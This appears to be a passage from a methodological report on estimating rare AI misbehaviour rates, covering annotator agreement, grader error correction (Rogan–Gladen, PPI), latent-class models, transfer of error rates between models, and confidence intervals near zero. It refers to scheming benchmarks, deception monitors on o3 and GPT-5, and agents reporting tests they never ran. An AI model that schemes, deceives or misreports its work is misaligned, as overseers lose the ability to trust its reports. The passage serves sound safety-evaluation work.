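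OpenAI warned that with events this rare, small differences in measurement can significantly affect the reported numbers, and that its estimates might change materially as its definitions and methods developed. For example, wrongly classifying one unaffected user in 1,400 would produce a figure of 0.07% even if there were no real cases. If one flagged conversation is enough to count a user, and a typical user has 20 conversations a week, wrongly flagging about one conversation in 29,000 would produce the same figure.

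In the same announcement, OpenAI reports that clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging whether ChatGPT's responses to people in difficulty were desirable, so this figure doesn't measure the reliability of the 0.07% and 0.15% estimates. OpenAI gives no agreement figure for the detection of the rare conversations. The clinicians' ratings were used to compare two models, and GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o. Undesired responses were presumably common in that comparison, because OpenAI picked difficult conversations for it. Random disagreement there would tend to make the two models look more alike, not create a difference between them. If the clinicians had disagreed 23% to 29% of the time about which users showed signs of psychosis, an estimate of 0.07% would have been useless.

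Careful annotators can still disagree about what counts as misbehaviour. OpenAI notes that experts can similarly differ about what the best response looks like. The labelled coding transcripts that OpenAI used to test its monitor contained three times as many borderline cases as clear ones, so counting the borderline cases quadruples the number of positives. Reading the transcripts more carefully would not settle whether to count them, but an evaluator can at least publish one rate for the clear cases and another that includes the borderline ones.

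### Cohen's κ when positives are rare

Evaluators usually report agreement between annotators as a percentage or as Cohen's κ (kappa), which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (po − pe) / (1 − pe)

Here po is the share of items on which two annotators agree, and pe is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label at their usual rate. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and a κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

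κ depends heavily on how common the positives are. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, use the example of two vets who examined the left eyes of 60 dogs to decide which were fit for breeding. The vets agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%. They passed 52 of these and failed only one, and κ was 0.18. When Kowalska and colleagues changed the data so that 27 of the 53 agreed verdicts were passes and 26 were failures, κ rose to 0.77, with the same seven disagreements.

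The effect is stronger in the running example. Suppose two annotators each recognise every real case and independently mark 0.5% of innocent transcripts by mistake. The table compares their agreement on the 20,000 transcripts with their agreement on a set where half are real cases.

| | 0.2% real cases | 50% real cases |
|---|---|---|
| Overall agreement | 99.0% | 99.5% |
| Cohen's κ | 0.28 | 0.99 |
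| Positive agreement | 29% | 99.5% |
| Prevalence- and bias-adjusted κ | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Positive agreement is the share of one annotator's marks that the other also makes, averaged over the two annotators. The adjusted κ is twice the overall agreement, minus one.

Unadjusted κ is the more useful figure for a rate of rare misbehaviour, although statisticians have long complained that it is too low for rare categories. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* describes it as tending to underestimate agreement on them, partly because it treats annotators as if they might always be guessing. Each annotator marks about 140 transcripts, and about 100 of those marks are wrong. The κ of 0.28 and the positive agreement of 29% are both low enough to show a problem, while the adjusted κ of 0.98 makes the labels look reliable.

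A high κ from a balanced set is weak evidence about errors on rare positives. For example, *scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports a κ of 1.00 on 35 transcripts, but this came from three classes of similar size and a single annotator. The most informative figures to publish are the counts for each pair of labels (both positive, both negative, and each kind of disagreement), taken from transcripts with roughly the same share of real cases as the test. These counts still measure only consistency, because two annotators who have learned the same mistaken rule will agree even when both are wrong.

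### SchemeArena's human study

*SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) presents 400 scenarios that test whether agents covertly pursue misaligned goals, with a grader based on the language model Qwen3-32B. To check the grader, people labelled 250 randomly chosen transcripts. Two annotators independently labelled 50 of these, and their agreement score was 0.78, which Ruan and colleagues call substantial.

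They do not say which statistic the 0.78 is. If it is the plain share of matching labels, the annotators disagreed on 11 of the 50 transcripts. If it is κ, they disagreed on only about three, assuming scheming was as common among the 50 as in the whole human study. Either way, the score comes from a set in which people judged about 83% of transcripts to be scheming, so it gives almost no information about how often annotators would mark innocent transcripts as scheming in a test where nearly all are innocent.

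Ruan and colleagues report that the grader had an accuracy of 83.03%, a precision of 83.03% and a recall of 100%, and conclude that it keeps both false positives and false negatives low. These three numbers are compatible only if the grader flagged every transcript in the set, which means its specificity and Youden's J there were both zero. A grader that always answered "scheming" would have had the same scores, including the F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 90.73%.

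The grader does leave some transcripts unflagged outside the human study. When Ruan and colleagues removed the long-term goals, the pressure and the hints from the scenarios, it flagged 22% to 32% of transcripts, depending on the model. But the human study provides no evidence that those flags were right, since the grader had flagged every transcript in it that people judged innocent. Ruan and colleagues caution that their rates describe stress tests, not how often agents scheme in ordinary use.

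The human annotators and the grader also used the same criteria and decision rules. A transcript counts as scheming if it contains some sign of a misaligned goal and some sign of concealment, and a merely suggestive sign of covert action satisfies both. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that this criterion could in principle cover harmless actions, although they say such actions always accompanied misaligned intent in their scenarios. If the criterion is too broad, annotators who apply it faithfully will confirm the grader's false alarms.

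### When the labels depend on the grader

Labels can also become less useful as a check on the grader if annotators know its verdict. Suppose annotators see the grader's explanations while reviewing the running example's 136 flags, and are persuaded to accept 20 of the 100 false ones. They would confirm 56 cases instead of 36, raising the reviewed rate from 0.18% to 0.28% and the grader's apparent precision from 26% to 41%. Even if the verdict is hidden, annotators can infer it if they know that they see only flagged transcripts, which mixing in unflagged ones prevents.

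The grader can also come to depend on the labels, when evaluators adjust it to fit them. Suppose the grader makes two mistakes on 400 labelled innocent transcripts, and the evaluator adds instructions to the rubric until both disappear. If those instructions correct only those two mistakes, the grader will still make about 100 false flags in the full collection, and the raw rate will stay at 0.68%. But its specificity on the 400 is now 100%, so the Rogan–Gladen formula subtracts nothing for false positives and gives a corrected rate of 0.76%. Using labels that nobody consulted while writing the rubric would avoid this.

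Even annotators who work alone can make the same mistakes as the grader. Torrance (1994), in *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests*, points out that several clinicians are likely to misjudge patients close to the dividing line between sick and healthy in the same way, especially if the clinicians have similar training. A person and a language model using the same rubric could likewise both mislabel a borderline transcript. They could also both believe an agent's convincing report of tests it never ran, if the transcript does not include the tool's output. If the grader misses four real cases and the annotators miss the same four, the grader's sensitivity will appear to be 100%.

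### Second readings and adjudication

A second reading is most valuable where a single label can change the estimate a lot. In the audit where people read every flag and 1,000 of the 19,864 unflagged transcripts, an annotator with a 0.5% false-positive rate would wrongly mark about five of the 1,000. Each stands for 19.9 transcripts, so the five errors would add about 100 cases to the estimate for a collection that contains 40.

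Having a second person read only the marked transcripts should remove most of these errors with about five extra readings. Some may remain, because a transcript that misled one reader is more likely than average to mislead another. If one in five remains, the audit still overstates the total by about 20 cases, or half the true number. It is therefore worth giving the second reader more evidence than the first had, such as the files the agent changed or the result of rerunning its tests.

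Rereading only the transcripts the first annotator marked positive cannot recover the real cases that annotator missed. This is usually acceptable when misbehaviour is rare. If the true rate is 0.2%, missing 10% of real cases lowers the estimate by only 0.02 percentage points. Having two people read all 1,000 transcripts, with a third to settle disagreements, would find most of the missed cases and show how often the annotators disagree, but it would take about 2,010 readings instead of 1,005.

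Adjudicating only the transcripts on which the annotator and the grader disagree leaves their shared mistakes in place. If both wrongly label the same 20 transcripts as misbehaviour, nobody will check those again, and the final rate will be 0.3% even if the adjudicator settles every disagreement correctly. The transcripts that both label as misbehaviour are few enough to adjudicate in full.

An evaluator could instead leave the errors in and correct for them statistically. Choi and colleagues show how to recover the true rate from the rate that people report:

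θ = (r − a) / (s − a)

This is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to people and, as before, a few hundred adjudicated transcripts are too few to measure *a* precisely enough. Choi and colleagues note that if nobody has measured the annotators' error rates, one label per transcript is generally not enough to determine the true rate, however many transcripts people label.

### Estimating errors without a correct answer

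Latent-class models estimate annotators' error rates without adjudicated labels. They treat the truth about each transcript as an unobserved ("latent") variable and infer it from the pattern of agreement among annotators. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a version for medical records, in which several observers might record different answers for the same patient. Applied to transcripts, the algorithm starts with a guess at each true label, such as the majority label. It calculates each annotator's error rates as if the guess were right, uses those rates to estimate how likely each transcript is to be a real case, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing. An annotator who often contradicts reliable colleagues ends up with less influence than in a simple majority vote.

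Hui and Walter showed that two tests can be enough if people apply both to two populations with different rates of the disease. Each population gives four combinations of results, and since their shares must add up to 100%, only three are free to vary. The two populations therefore give six observed quantities for six unknowns: two sensitivities, two specificities and two true rates. The equations also have a second solution, in which the sick and the healthy are swapped, but an analyst can rule it out by assuming that the tests are better than chance.

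They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The model estimated that 2.7% of the school group and 72% of the sanatorium group had tuberculosis. It also estimated that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of real cases and the Tine test 3.1%, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% that the original sanatorium study reported for 362 patients with proven tuberculosis. Because all 362 were ill, their results could not be used to check the false-positive rates, which matter most when positives are rare. The model's estimate of the Mantoux test's false-positive rate was 0.67%, with a standard error of 0.38 percentage points.

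The method also requires each test to have the same error rates in both populations, and the two tests to be conditionally independent. Conditional independence means that once a patient's true state is known, the result of one test gives no further information about the result of the other. Hui and Walter considered this reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is less convincing in their own example, because both tests look for a reaction in the skin of the arm.

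A failure of this assumption is especially harmful when misbehaviour is rare. If three annotators read all 20,000 transcripts in the running example, recognise the 40 real cases, and all mislabel the same 100 innocent ones as misbehaviour, they will agree on every transcript. A latent-class model fitted to their labels would estimate that the annotators never err and that the true rate is 0.70%, and no check of the labels alone could reveal the error.

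Less extreme dependence has a similar effect. Torrance simulated three or four observers whose errors tended to coincide. When the condition affected fewer than half the subjects, the models usually overestimated how common it was. They also overestimated the accuracy of the observers who shared errors and underestimated that of any independent observer. Torrance found the danger greatest when the condition is rare and false positives are frequent. An evaluator who combined two graders based on similar language models with one independent human annotator could therefore give the human's labels too little weight.

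Newer statistical models can allow for shared errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) presents one for repeated verdicts from a language model, which are likely to contain the same mistakes. But *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* explains that the analyst needs to know which errors are related, ideally from understanding how each test works. Three annotators provide seven free quantities for seven unknowns, which leaves none to test the assumption that their errors are independent. A fourth annotator provides 15 quantities for nine unknowns, so the analyst can at least check whether the model fits. However, a fourth annotator using the same rubric may still make the same mistakes as the others. For misbehaviour that leaves a trace outside the transcript, such as a deleted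 file, a script that inspects the file system would be closer to Hui and Walter's pairing of an X-ray with a blood test.

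## Using error rates measured on one model or dataset for another

Human labels are expensive, so an evaluator would like to measure a grader's error rates once and apply them to every later model and test. This works only if the quantity the correction relies on is the same in the old and new transcripts, and each estimator relies on a different quantity. When misbehaviour is rare, a small change in the grader's false-positive rate can make the estimate wrong by more than the true rate of misbehaviour.

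### What each estimator assumes

Lee and colleagues compare five estimators in a simulation where the calibration set and the test set have different true rates. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% in both sets. The true rate is 50% in the test set and ranges from 25% to 75% in the calibration set. Rogan–Gladen stays unbiased because it requires only that the judge's sensitivity and specificity be the same in both sets. The three other methods that use human labels are biased whenever the two true rates differ. With a calibration rate of 25%, their formulas give expected estimates of 40% for plain PPI, 32% for correction by precision and 25% for the human labels alone, while the judge's raw rate is 60%.

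The table shows the results of the same five estimators on the running example, assuming the grader's sensitivity and specificity don't change between sets. The calibration set is either a set of transcripts from an earlier model that misbehaved in 1% of them, or a balanced set in which half the transcripts are real cases of misbehaviour. The figures don't include sampling error.

| Estimator | What must stay the same | Estimate using the earlier model | Estimate using the balanced set |
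|---|---|---|---|
| Raw rate | Nothing, but it is uncorrected | 0.68% | 0.68% |
| Human labels only | True rate | 1.00% | 50% |
| Plain PPI | Average gap between verdict and label | 0.28% | 5.4% |
| Correction by precision | Share of real cases among flagged and among unflagged transcripts | 0.54% | 9.7% |
| Rogan–Gladen | Sensitivity and specificity | 0.20% | 0.20% |

Correction by precision fails because precision falls when the true rate falls. A developer who had cut misbehaviour from 1% to 0.2% would report 0.54%, showing only a little over half of the improvement. PPI++ gives almost the same figure if its weight λ is tuned on the earlier model. Plain PPI has a bias of (1 − J) times the difference between the two true rates. This bias is small for a good grader unless the calibration set is heavily enriched.

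In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, James Fiedler of the job site Indeed proves that the only value of λ that removes the bias in PPI++ is 1/J, and that PPI++ with this value is exactly the Rogan–Gladen estimator. An evaluator who wants to use one model's labels for another therefore has to accept Rogan–Gladen's assumption and its division by J.

Other recent methods don't avoid this problem. Shen and colleagues' constrained method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled transcripts come from the same model. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* leaves changes in the true rate and in response style to future work.

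Lee and colleagues defend the assumption of stable error rates because evaluators usually run the same judge with the same instructions on both sets. The rates can still differ if some transcripts are harder to grade and one set contains more of them. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of short innocent transcripts and 4.1% of long ones. If 10% of the earlier model's transcripts are long, its overall false-positive rate is 0.5%. If 20% of the new model's transcripts are long, the rate rises to 0.9%, even though the judge's error rate on each kind of transcript is unchanged. The Rogan–Gladen correction with the old rates would then estimate a misbehaviour rate of 0.65% when the true rate is 0.2%.

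Lee and colleagues suggest measuring the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's estimate, and averaging the results. This works for differences that the evaluator has thought of and can measure, but it divides an already small number of labels among several groups.

### The deception rates of o3 and GPT-5

Figures in OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) show how much these assumptions can matter. OpenAI ran a monitor over the written reasoning of two models in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged deception in about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1% of those from GPT-5's reasoning version. OpenAI estimated the monitor's precision at 81% and its recall (sensitivity) at 84% on a separate internal dataset of deceptive and non-deceptive conversations, but doesn't state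 what share of that dataset was deceptive or which models produced it.

OpenAI published the flagged shares without correcting them. The simplest correction multiplies each share by the precision, which removes the false flags, and divides by the sensitivity, which adds the missed cases. This gives 4.6% for o3 and 2.0% for GPT-5. Both figures are close to the raw ones because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. The reduction from o3 to GPT-5 is still 56%.

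That calculation assumes a precision of 81% for both models, which is unlikely if one deceives less than half as often as the other. Suppose instead that the 81% describes o3's conversations and that the false-positive rate is what stays constant. False flags then make up 19% of o3's 4.8%, which means that the monitor wrongly flags about 0.96% of honest responses. Applying this rate to GPT-5 gives

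(0.021 − 0.0096) / (0.84 − 0.0096) = 1.4%

The reduction would then be 70% instead of 56%, and the monitor's precision on GPT-5 would be only about 55%.

The internal dataset may not have resembled either model's conversations. If half of its conversations were deceptive, a precision of 81% and a recall of 84% imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. That rate could not have carried over to o3, because it is four times the total share of o3's responses that the monitor flagged. Even if only 10% of the conversations were deceptive, the implied false-positive rate is 2.2%, which puts the corrected rate for GPT-5 slightly below zero.

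The false-positive rate may also have differed between the two models. GPT-5 was worse than o3 in one category of deception, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them. OpenAI notes that many of these cases had no relevant sources to cite. If a human reviewer would call those responses honest, the monitor raised this kind of false alarm more often on GPT-5.

People could largely settle whether precision differs between the models by labelling flagged responses from each. With 200 labelled flags per model, they could estimate a precision of 81% to within about 5 percentage points and one of 55% to within about 7, which is more than enough to tell the two apart.

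### How a difference in error rates becomes bias

Fiedler derives the bias that results from using one model's error rates to correct another's:

bias = [ θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0 ] / J

Here θ is the new model's true rate, J is the grader's Youden's J on the old model, and Δq1 and Δq0 are the changes in the grader's sensitivity and specificity from the old model to the new one. Dividing by J magnifies any such change, just as it magnifies sampling error.

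For rare misbehaviour, the formula puts nearly all the weight on differences in specificity, as the variance formula does. If the specificity in the running example drops from 99.5% on the old model to 99.3% on the new one, the corrected rate rises from 0.2% to about 0.42%. If the sensitivity drops from 90% to 70%, a hundred times as large a change, the corrected rate falls only to about 0.16%. Differences in sensitivity have the larger weight in Fiedler, which studies accuracy on exam questions, because the "positive" there is a correct answer and usually the more common outcome.

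Comparisons between models are no safer, because any difference in false-positive rates carries over into the estimated difference. Take the developer who halves the true rate from 0.2% to 0.1%. If the grader's false-positive rate is 0.5% on the old model and 0.6% on the new one, the raw rate rises from 0.68% to 0.69%, and the new model looks slightly worse than the old one.

Fiedler's simulations compare two models whose accuracy differs by five percentage points. When J differs by 0.05 between the models, Rogan–Gladen intervals based on shared error rates contain the true difference less often than they should, even with a moderately good judge, and coverage worsens as J falls. In another set of simulations, the judge has a J of 0.3 on one model and a progressively higher J on the other. Once the gap reaches 0.3, correcting with shared error rates gives more bias and worse coverage than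 using the raw rates. Measuring the error rates separately for each model removes much of the bias but can leave very wide intervals. PPI++ with labels from both models performs best, and its coverage stays close to 95% as the judge's quality varies.

### A comparison with the wrong sign

Fiedler found a more serious failure in real data from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from each response and asked a larger model whether the remaining reasoning led to the correct answer. The answer key provided the true labels, so human error did not affect the comparison.

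Fiedler used a random third of the questions as the calibration set. For the shared correction, he used labels for Qwen only, treating Qwen as an existing model with labels and Gemma as a new one without them. Gemma answered 76.6% of the biology questions correctly and Qwen 71.8%. The table shows the estimated difference, Gemma minus Qwen, in percentage points with 95% intervals.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
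|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Rogan–Gladen with Qwen's error rates for both | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Rogan–Gladen with separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| PPI++ with labels from both models | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

The raw verdicts already favoured the wrong model. The shared correction roughly doubled or tripled the apparent size of this error, and its intervals still excluded zero. PPI++, using the same total number of labels divided between the models, got the direction right but overstated the difference.

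The judges were much worse at assessing Gemma than Qwen. Mistral Large accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's, so correcting Gemma's score with Qwen's error rates treated many of Gemma's correct answers as wrong. Mistral's J was 0.38 on Qwen and 0.09 on Gemma. The other judge, Gemma 4, had a similar gap (0.53 on Qwen and 0.18 on Gemma), even though Gemma was from its own family.

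### Checking whether J is stable

Fiedler proposes two checks before an evaluator trusts a corrected comparison. J should be high enough on each model to give stable estimates, and the difference in J between them, ΔJ, should be close to zero. On the biology questions, ΔJ was −0.29 for Mistral Large, with an interval from −0.46 to −0.13, so the comparison would clearly have failed the second check.

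An interval for ΔJ that includes zero is weaker evidence. On the mathematics questions, the two models' accuracy differed by only 0.3 points, and the ΔJ intervals included zero with both judges. Yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind with Mistral Large as judge and 5.7 points behind with Gemma 4 as judge, and the intervals for both gaps excluded zero. Fiedler therefore treats a ΔJ near zero as necessary but not sufficient for using a shared correction, and advises evaluators to weaken their claims when their checks fail instead of picking the estimator with the most favourable result.

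ΔJ can also miss a difference when two changes offset each other. On engineering questions, Mistral Large rejected 79.6% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 63.7% of Gemma's, a clear difference. It was slightly better at accepting Gemma's correct answers, so the interval for ΔJ included zero (−0.25 to 0.04). The shared correction estimated Gemma's lead at 20.8 points, when the true lead was 1.2.

J gives equal weight to sensitivity and specificity, which is a serious weakness when misbehaviour is rare, because the bias then depends almost entirely on specificity. Suppose the grader in the running example flags a new model's outputs slightly more readily, so that its sensitivity rises from 90% to 91% and its specificity falls from 99.5% to 98.5%. ΔJ is zero, but correcting with the old error rates now gives 1.3% instead of 0.2%, even if the true rate hasn't changed. An evaluator should therefore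 report the difference in specificity separately.

Measuring that difference by labelling randomly chosen transcripts is usually impractical. With 100 real cases and 400 innocent transcripts from each model, the 95% margin for ΔJ is about eight percentage points, nearly all of it from uncertainty in sensitivity. A difference of only 0.1 percentage points in the false-positive rate would be enough to hide a halving of the true rate. To detect a difference that small, people would have to label about 40,000 innocent transcripts from each model.

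### A detector that met its benchmark and failed on websites

AI-text detectors offer an unusually large test of whether a false-positive rate measured on one dataset holds on another. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) used about 5.1 million pages archived between 2019 and 2026 to estimate how much of the public web contains AI-written text. They set the threshold of their main detector, an open model from Pangram, so that it wrongly flagged 1% of the human-written text in a benchmark.

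Visokay and colleagues then ran the detector on pages archived before 2022, when very little AI-written text was online, so almost every flag had to be false. It flagged 4.5% of English pages and 28.5% of pages that combined English with another language. If they had applied Rogan–Gladen with the benchmark's 1% false-positive rate and a sensitivity of 72.5%, they would have estimated that AI wrote about 5% of the English pages and 38% of the bilingual ones.

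As a check, they ran a stronger commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the open detector had flagged.

The false flags also clustered by website, which suggests that site templates, rather than the writing itself, triggered many of them. On English pages, the false-positive rate ranged from 2.2% on .edu sites to 5.2% on .com sites and was highest for long texts. A second detector, Binoculars, had the opposite pattern by length, with a rate of 6.9% on the shortest pages and 1.3% on the longest. The false-positive rate would therefore differ between old and new pages if the mix of sites or lengths had changed, and the pages did get longer over the period.

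Clustering matters for AI transcripts too, because a calibration set drawn from a few tasks can easily miss the task whose files or log format triggers the grader. Visokay and colleagues used old pages, which came from the same source as the new ones and needed no labels, to estimate a separate specificity for each combination of detector, language, type of site, length and position in the web's network of links. Most evaluators of AI misbehaviour lack this large advantage, because there was no period in which AI agents existed but could not misbehave.

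Even so, the old pages can't be used to measure sensitivity, and Visokay and colleagues had no labelled AI-written pages from the web. On benchmark texts that the main detector had not trained on, sensitivity ranged from 66% to 100% depending on the source. Including a benchmark that overlapped with the detector's training data would have raised the combined sensitivity for fully AI-written English text from 72.5% to 89.9%, and lowered the estimated share of AI-written pages by about a fifth. Their model lets sensitivity shift once, at the start of 2022, but they can't distinguish such a shift from a change in the true rate with their data, so they had to assume how large the shift could be.

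### Predicting a judge's errors on new models

If a judge's error rates are stable, labels from a few models should be enough to correct its verdicts on many others. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested this on feedback that 14 language models wrote about 366 faulty programs by high-school students. Each model also judged the feedback from all 14, including its own. People labelled the feedback from six of the models. Labels for one of these already existed, and labelling the other five took about 200 hours.

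The judges were lenient, with most accepting more than 96% of valid feedback but rejecting less than 25% of invalid feedback. Jain and colleagues apply the identity for the raw rate to each pair of writer and judge, treating valid feedback as the positive class. The 14 writers and 14 judges give 196 observed shares of accepted feedback and 42 unknowns: each writer's true share of valid feedback, and each judge's rates of accepting valid feedback and rejecting invalid feedback. The researchers estimate the unknowns with a regression that fits the observed shares and penalises departures from the human labels where these exist.

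Without any labels, the largest error in a model's estimated share of valid feedback was 15.8 percentage points, because the regression could fit the lenient verdicts equally well by treating the feedback as good. Labels from one model reduced the error to about the 2.8 points of the best voting method, and labels from five reduced it to 1.2 points.

The last figure is less impressive than it looks. It comes from predicting each of six labelled models from the other five. For five of the six, between 92.8% and 95.4% of the feedback was valid, so guessing the median of the other five models would have given an average error of just 1.8 points. An error of 1.2 points would also be six times the true rate in the running example.

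Jain and colleagues call stable error rates a strong assumption and acknowledge that a judge's ability to spot invalid feedback might depend on the type of error or the model that wrote the feedback. Fiedler's biology questions are a clear example of such dependence. Adding more judges to the regression would not help if they were all less accurate on the new model's output.

### Real cases that someone staged

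Evaluators also often use a sensitivity measured on another model or dataset, because they rarely have enough natural cases to measure it themselves. They can create cases by changing a task until a model misbehaves, or by having a language model write the whole transcript. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) takes the starting points of its test cases from existing benchmarks and has one model, Gemma 4, write everything else. As part of its validation, it runs other models as monitors to check whether the results depend on Gemma both writing and judging the transcripts.

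Mohl and colleagues were more cautious with staged cases. Their natural transcripts for developing graders contained few clear violations, so they altered tasks and prompts to produce more. They used the staged cases only for development and excluded them from the final measurements of sensitivity.

Staged cases are likely to be easier to detect when the people creating them aim for clear examples. OpenAI's monitor for coding agents had a sensitivity of about 76% across clear and borderline cases, but it missed many more of the borderline ones. A staged set containing only clear cases would have given an estimate of 98%.

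In the running example, suppose the grader catches 90% of staged cases but only 45% of natural ones. The raw rate falls to 0.59%, and the Rogan–Gladen correction, using the 90% sensitivity from staged cases, gives 0.10%, half the true rate. Staged cases that are easier to catch than natural ones therefore make a model look safer than it is.

The web study shows that a detector can perform much worse on real data than on benchmarks. Binoculars caught between 36% and 73% of the AI-written English text in the benchmarks. When Visokay and colleagues fitted their model to actual web pages, they estimated that Binoculars' J was close to zero, which means it barely distinguished AI-written pages from human ones.

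An evaluator can check whether the sensitivity measured on staged cases holds for natural ones. To do this, they find natural cases without the grader's help, for example from user complaints or a script that checks for deleted files, and count how many the grader catches. Even 20 such cases would be enough to reveal a drop in sensitivity from 90% to 45%. The evaluator would still learn little about misbehaviour that neither users nor scripts detect.

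### What to label again

When the tested model changes, the most useful transcripts to label are the ones flagged on the new model. In the running example, labelling all 136 flagged transcripts would give the new model's false-positive rate to within a standard error of 0.05 percentage points. Matching that precision with a random sample would take almost 20,000 labels. The evaluator then needs to borrow only the sensitivity, not the specificity. Dividing the 36 confirmed cases by the borrowed sensitivity of 0.9 gives an estimate of 40. If the new model's sensitivity is actually 80%, people will confirm about 32 cases and the estimate will be 36, or 0.18%, instead of 40. This error is much smaller than the error a borrowed specificity could cause.

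A random sample of the new model's unflagged transcripts is also worth labelling, mainly to catch a large drop in the grader's sensitivity. This matters most when the new model writes its reasoning differently or hides it, because the grader may lack evidence it previously relied on.

Replacing the grader, or rewording its instructions, takes fewer new labels. Fiedler points out that a new grader can run on the existing labelled set without further human work. This is straightforward if people labelled a random sample. If they labelled only transcripts the old grader flagged, they will also need to label the ones that only the new grader flags. If new instructions change what counts as misbehaviour, some of the old human labels will be wrong, especially on borderline cases.

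A change of task can alter both error rates. If the new test contains the same kinds of task in different proportions, the evaluator can reweight error rates measured separately for each kind. For a new kind of task, such as research instead of coding, the old labels can't establish either error rate, so the evaluator needs to label both flagged and unflagged transcripts from the new task.

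## Confidence intervals for corrected rates near zero

A corrected rate needs a confidence interval because the evaluator knows the grader's error rates only approximately, even when they are the same on new transcripts as on old ones. The usual interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, assumes that estimates vary symmetrically around the true value from one study to the next. That is roughly true when a study contains dozens of real cases and dozens of grader mistakes, but the interval can be badly wrong when the study contains two or fewer of either.

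### Standard errors from tiny counts

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of runs and a perfect grader reads 100 of them. There is a 37% chance that none contains the misbehaviour. The estimated rate and its standard error are then both zero, so the 95% confidence interval computed from them runs from 0% to 0%. An interval that should exclude the true rate 5% of the time therefore excludes it at least 37% of the time. If one of the 100 runs contains the misbehaviour, the interval runs from −0.95% to 2.95%, and about a quarter of it covers negative rates, which are impossible.

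The bootstrap, which recalculates an estimate on many samples drawn with replacement from the original data, does not solve this. In the running example, the grader has a 13% chance of making no mistakes on 400 labelled innocent transcripts. If it makes none, every resample of those 400 verdicts also contains none, so the estimated specificity is always 100%. With a raw rate of 0.68%, the bootstrap interval for the corrected rate would be roughly 0.6% to 0.9%, although the true rate is 0.2%. The interval reflects variation in the flags and in the estimated sensitivity, but not uncertainty about the specificity, because the calibration set contains no false positives to resample.

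### Negative estimates

The corrected rate is negative whenever the raw rate is lower than the measured false-positive rate. Evaluators tend to report negative estimates as zero, and Lee and colleagues truncate their intervals in the same way. A true rate cannot be negative, but reporting only zero discards information in the untruncated figures.

Publishing only "0%" hides how precise the estimate is. Suppose one evaluator finds four false flags among 400 innocent transcripts and gets a corrected rate of −0.36%, with an interval from −1.5% to 0.7%. Another labels 40,000 innocent transcripts, finds a false-positive rate equal to the raw rate, and gets a corrected rate of zero, with an interval from −0.16% to 0.16%. If both publish "0%", readers cannot tell that the upper limit of the first interval is more than four times that of the second.

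Truncating the interval at zero can also hide evidence that the correction is unreliable. Suppose the grader flags 0.3% of 20,000 new transcripts, but in the calibration set it wrongly flagged 15 of 1,000 transcripts without misbehaviour and caught 90 of 100 with it. Lee and colleagues' interval is then −2.4% to −0.6%, which truncation changes to 0% to 0%. The original interval is negative most likely because the grader's false-positive rate is lower on the new transcripts than on the calibration set. The evaluator should discard the correction rather than report a rate of exactly zero.

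Averages of truncated estimates are also biased upward. If a model never misbehaves in any of 20 settings, and each corrected rate has a standard error of 0.4 percentage points, about half of the estimates will be negative. Setting those to zero raises the expected average from 0% to 0.16%, which is close to the true rate in the running example. Publishing the untruncated estimate next to the truncated interval avoids all three problems.

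### When the grader flags nothing

For a count of zero, an evaluator can work out an upper limit directly. If each run independently has a chance θ of misbehaviour, the chance that n runs contain none is (1 − θ)^n. The upper limit is the rate at which a result this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small θ the logarithm of 1 − θ is close to −θ, so the solution is

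θ ≈ 3/n

If an evaluator sees no misbehaviour in n independent runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the misbehaviour rate is about 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand described this "rule of three" in 1983. With 100 runs the limit is 3%, so a model that misbehaves once in 40 runs could still produce that result. A limit of 0.2% requires 1,500 runs with no misbehaviour.

The rule assumes that the grader catches every case. If it catches only a share q1, each run has a chance θ·q1 of containing misbehaviour that the grader flags, and the limit becomes

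θ ≈ 3/(n·q1)

With 100 runs and no flags, the limit is 3.3% for a sensitivity of 90% and 6% for a sensitivity of 50%. It is more than 17% for a sensitivity of 17%, like that of the grader for broken tools that Mohl and colleagues tested. The formula doesn't include specificity, but the limit is valid whatever the false-positive rate, because false flags make a grader even less likely to flag nothing.

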